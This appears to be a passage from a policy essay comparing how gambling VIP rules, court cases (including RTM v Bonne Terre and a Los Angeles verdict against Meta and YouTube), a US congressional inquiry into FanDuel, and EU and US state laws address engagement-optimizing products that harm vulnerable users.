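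The effect of the VIP rules depends on what happened to the customers who left the schemes, and nobody appears to have followed them. They may have gambled less, carried on without the perks or moved to another company. Four operators told the Gambling Commission that some customers had gone elsewhere, possibly to illegal sites, though they did not blame the VIP rules alone. In 2020 the Commission had called the risk of customers moving to illegal sites "unsubstantiated" and said the answer was to pursue unlicensed operators, not to lower standards for licensed ones.

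Operators could also have moved their promotions outside the schemes. None of those surveyed said they offered bespoke bonuses or hospitality to selected customers who were not VIPs. But the guidance covers schemes with personalized rewards linked to high spending or frequent play, not one-off, non-personalized offers to large numbers of customers. It is unclear whether it covers a model that sends a standard free bet to whichever customers are most likely to respond, since the model may select people who spend very little. Other British customer protection rules still apply to those people, but the three VIP checks might not.

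The records needed to settle much of this already exist. Suppose former VIPs' monthly losses fell by £400 after they lost their status, while those of equally heavy gamblers who had never been VIPs fell by £100. The extra £300 would estimate how much the scheme had been adding to the VIPs' losses. A fall of £100 in both groups would support self-selection. The comparison group matters because the pandemic disrupted sport and closed casinos in 2020, which changed how everyone gambled. With questionnaire scores from before the VIPs lost their status, researchers could also test whether the effect was larger for problem gamblers, though most problem gamblers were never VIPs.

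### Consent and the Sky Betting case

The VIP rules require a company to check customers for vulnerability before offering them rewards. In *RTM v Bonne Terre*, a former customer of Sky Betting and Gaming sought a similar result under data protection law, which requires consent for some kinds of tracking and marketing.

He won in the High Court in January 2025. According to the Court of Appeal's summary, the trial judge thought consent had three parts: what the person actually had in mind, whether the choice was fully autonomous, and whether the company had good enough evidence of consent. The man had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but the judge found that, because of his gambling condition, his consent fell below the required standard on all three.

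If two customers tick the same box to receive free bets and one has a gambling disorder, then on the judge's approach that customer's consent could be invalid and the other's valid, although the company sees the same tick. To market lawfully, the company would have had to find out which customers were vulnerable, and risk scores misclassify some customers.

The Court of Appeal rejected this approach in April 2026 in favour of an objective test. It went further than Sky Betting had asked by holding that a company's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem is not relevant to whether the customer consented. Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had both argued that it was. A ticked box from someone the company knows to be addicted can therefore count as consent, provided it meets the objective criteria.

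The appeal left several matters open for the High Court. The judges held that profiling the man for marketing was not necessarily unlawful, but they did not find that it was lawful. Data protection law also requires companies to use personal data fairly, whether or not they have consent, and a company's knowledge of an addiction could matter more under that requirement. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warns companies that side remarks in the judgment may have made a different line of argument possible.

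The appeal court also did not decide whether the marketing made the man gamble more, as he claims. A court deciding that would need an estimate of how much the promotions added to his losses.

### The American inquiry into VIP schemes

American lawmakers are still asking for information. In August 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representatives Paul Tonko and Valerie Foushee wrote to FanDuel about Terry Thompson, the customer who received a personal video from Bryce Harper. According to the letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), Thompson wagered $18.5 million with FanDuel, lost more than $1.5 million and took out several mortgages to keep gambling. The company had also given him champagne and Super Bowl tickets. The lawmakers asked eight questions and demanded that FanDuel end its VIP scheme.

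FanDuel replied four days later that its review of a customer's history before an invitation also covers fraud and misuse of promotions. It did not mention checking whether the customer can afford the betting or where the money comes from. Britain requires both checks, and either might have raised questions about a customer who was mortgaging his home.

FanDuel also described a system that uses machine learning to detect deposits that are unusual for a customer. It prompts the customer to reconsider, and for the largest departures it requires them to deposit less or set a limit. This could interrupt someone who suddenly starts chasing losses. It is less likely to help someone who regularly deposits ruinous amounts, because a $2,000 deposit is normal for a customer who makes one every week.

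The company also has a policy of permanently excluding anyone who tells it they have a gambling problem. This protects people who speak up, but it also gives customers who want to keep betting a reason to say nothing. The British guidance warns of a milder form of this problem, that VIPs may delay seeking help for fear of losing their status.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the lawmakers called FanDuel's answers "misleading and incomplete" in September. In October they demanded copies of the celebrity videos and sent questions to more companies. *Blumenthal Widens VIP Probe to Sportsbooks, Kalshi and Polymarket* (Tupikova, 2026) lists these companies as DraftKings, BetMGM, Caesars, Fanatics and two prediction markets, where customers trade contracts on future events.

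Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer a letter, and DraftKings withheld its loss and revenue figures when it replied in November. State regulators have more leverage because they issue the licences. Louisiana, for example, gave DraftKings only a temporary permit, Pearson reported.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and running their products. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom court papers called K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps had made her a compulsive user and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

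The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was $1.8 million. Both companies said they would appeal.

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. This focus suits a complaint about engagement optimization, because the argument is that the product kept her watching regardless of the content.

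Meta argued that her difficulties came from other parts of her life, including her family, an argument that resembles the self-selection view. But the jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, not whether it was the sole cause or the largest one. Someone who already has serious problems can still get worse because of an app's design. The verdict therefore does not establish that the recommender singled her out, or that it treats vulnerable teenagers differently from others.

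Damages make it more expensive to harm users but do not limit how much harm a company can do. In the earlier promotion example, the company makes $50 on each vulnerable customer. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of winning $6 million in court, the expected cost would be $60 per customer, and the company would lose money on them. At one in 200,000, the expected cost would be $30 and the company would still profit. A single award of this size has little effect on Meta's finances, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and early verdicts influence what companies offer to settle the rest.

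### Four legal techniques compared

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

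The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's "objective" or only its "effect". It can therefore cover targeting that the system learned on its own, and a company could not defend itself just by showing that its managers asked only for revenue.

The Act's list of vulnerabilities is fairly narrow. An eating disorder or severe anxiety may count as a disability if it is serious and lasting. It is less clear whether a gambling disorder does, and the case for loneliness is weaker still. The Act's preamble indicates that ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself, so a betting company could argue that a bonus is a normal commercial offer.

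The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to users' mental well-being, at least once a year. They must then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit. These rules don't cover betting companies or most companion apps.

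In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalized feed, broke the Digital Services Act. It also preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm to children and vulnerable adults. TikTok disputes the findings, which are not final.

Some American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind all users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. Under that law, operators must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and people injured by a violation can sue.

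These laws combine detection with protections for everyone in a broad group, but they leave most of the incentive to maximize engagement in place. A lonely adult who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every night would never see a three-hour reminder. Neither law specifically bans the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues documented. Washington's law, due to take effect in January 2027, restricts manipulative engagement techniques, but only for minors.

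| Technique | Whom it protects | What triggers it | What it lacks as a subgroup constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exploitation (AI Act) | People with a listed vulnerability | Significant harm, actual or likely | A measured rate of harm in each group |
| Duty to assess risk (Digital Services Act) | All users of very large platforms | A serious risk that the platform identifies | A maximum level of harm |
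| Companion chatbot laws | Suicidal users, minors and, for some measures, everyone | A message, the user's age or time spent | A limit on harm from ordinary engagement |
| Product liability | Anyone who sues and proves harm | Injury that has already happened | Any limit in advance |

The ban in the AI Act comes closest to a subgroup constraint because it names groups and concerns harm within them. In the earlier example, an app harms 100 of its 200 vulnerable users and nobody else, so it harms only 1% of all users. If those 100 have a vulnerability listed in the Act and the app exploited it, the company could not defend itself by pointing to the low average.

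A subgroup constraint also needs a measure of harm, and Article 5 does not require companies to track one. A regulator would have to discover the harm and show that the system exploited the vulnerability, which is difficult when only the company knows which users its model selected. The Digital Services Act helps by letting approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study serious risks. They could use that data to compare harm in vulnerable groups with harm among other users, but neither law sets a numerical limit for acceptable harm.
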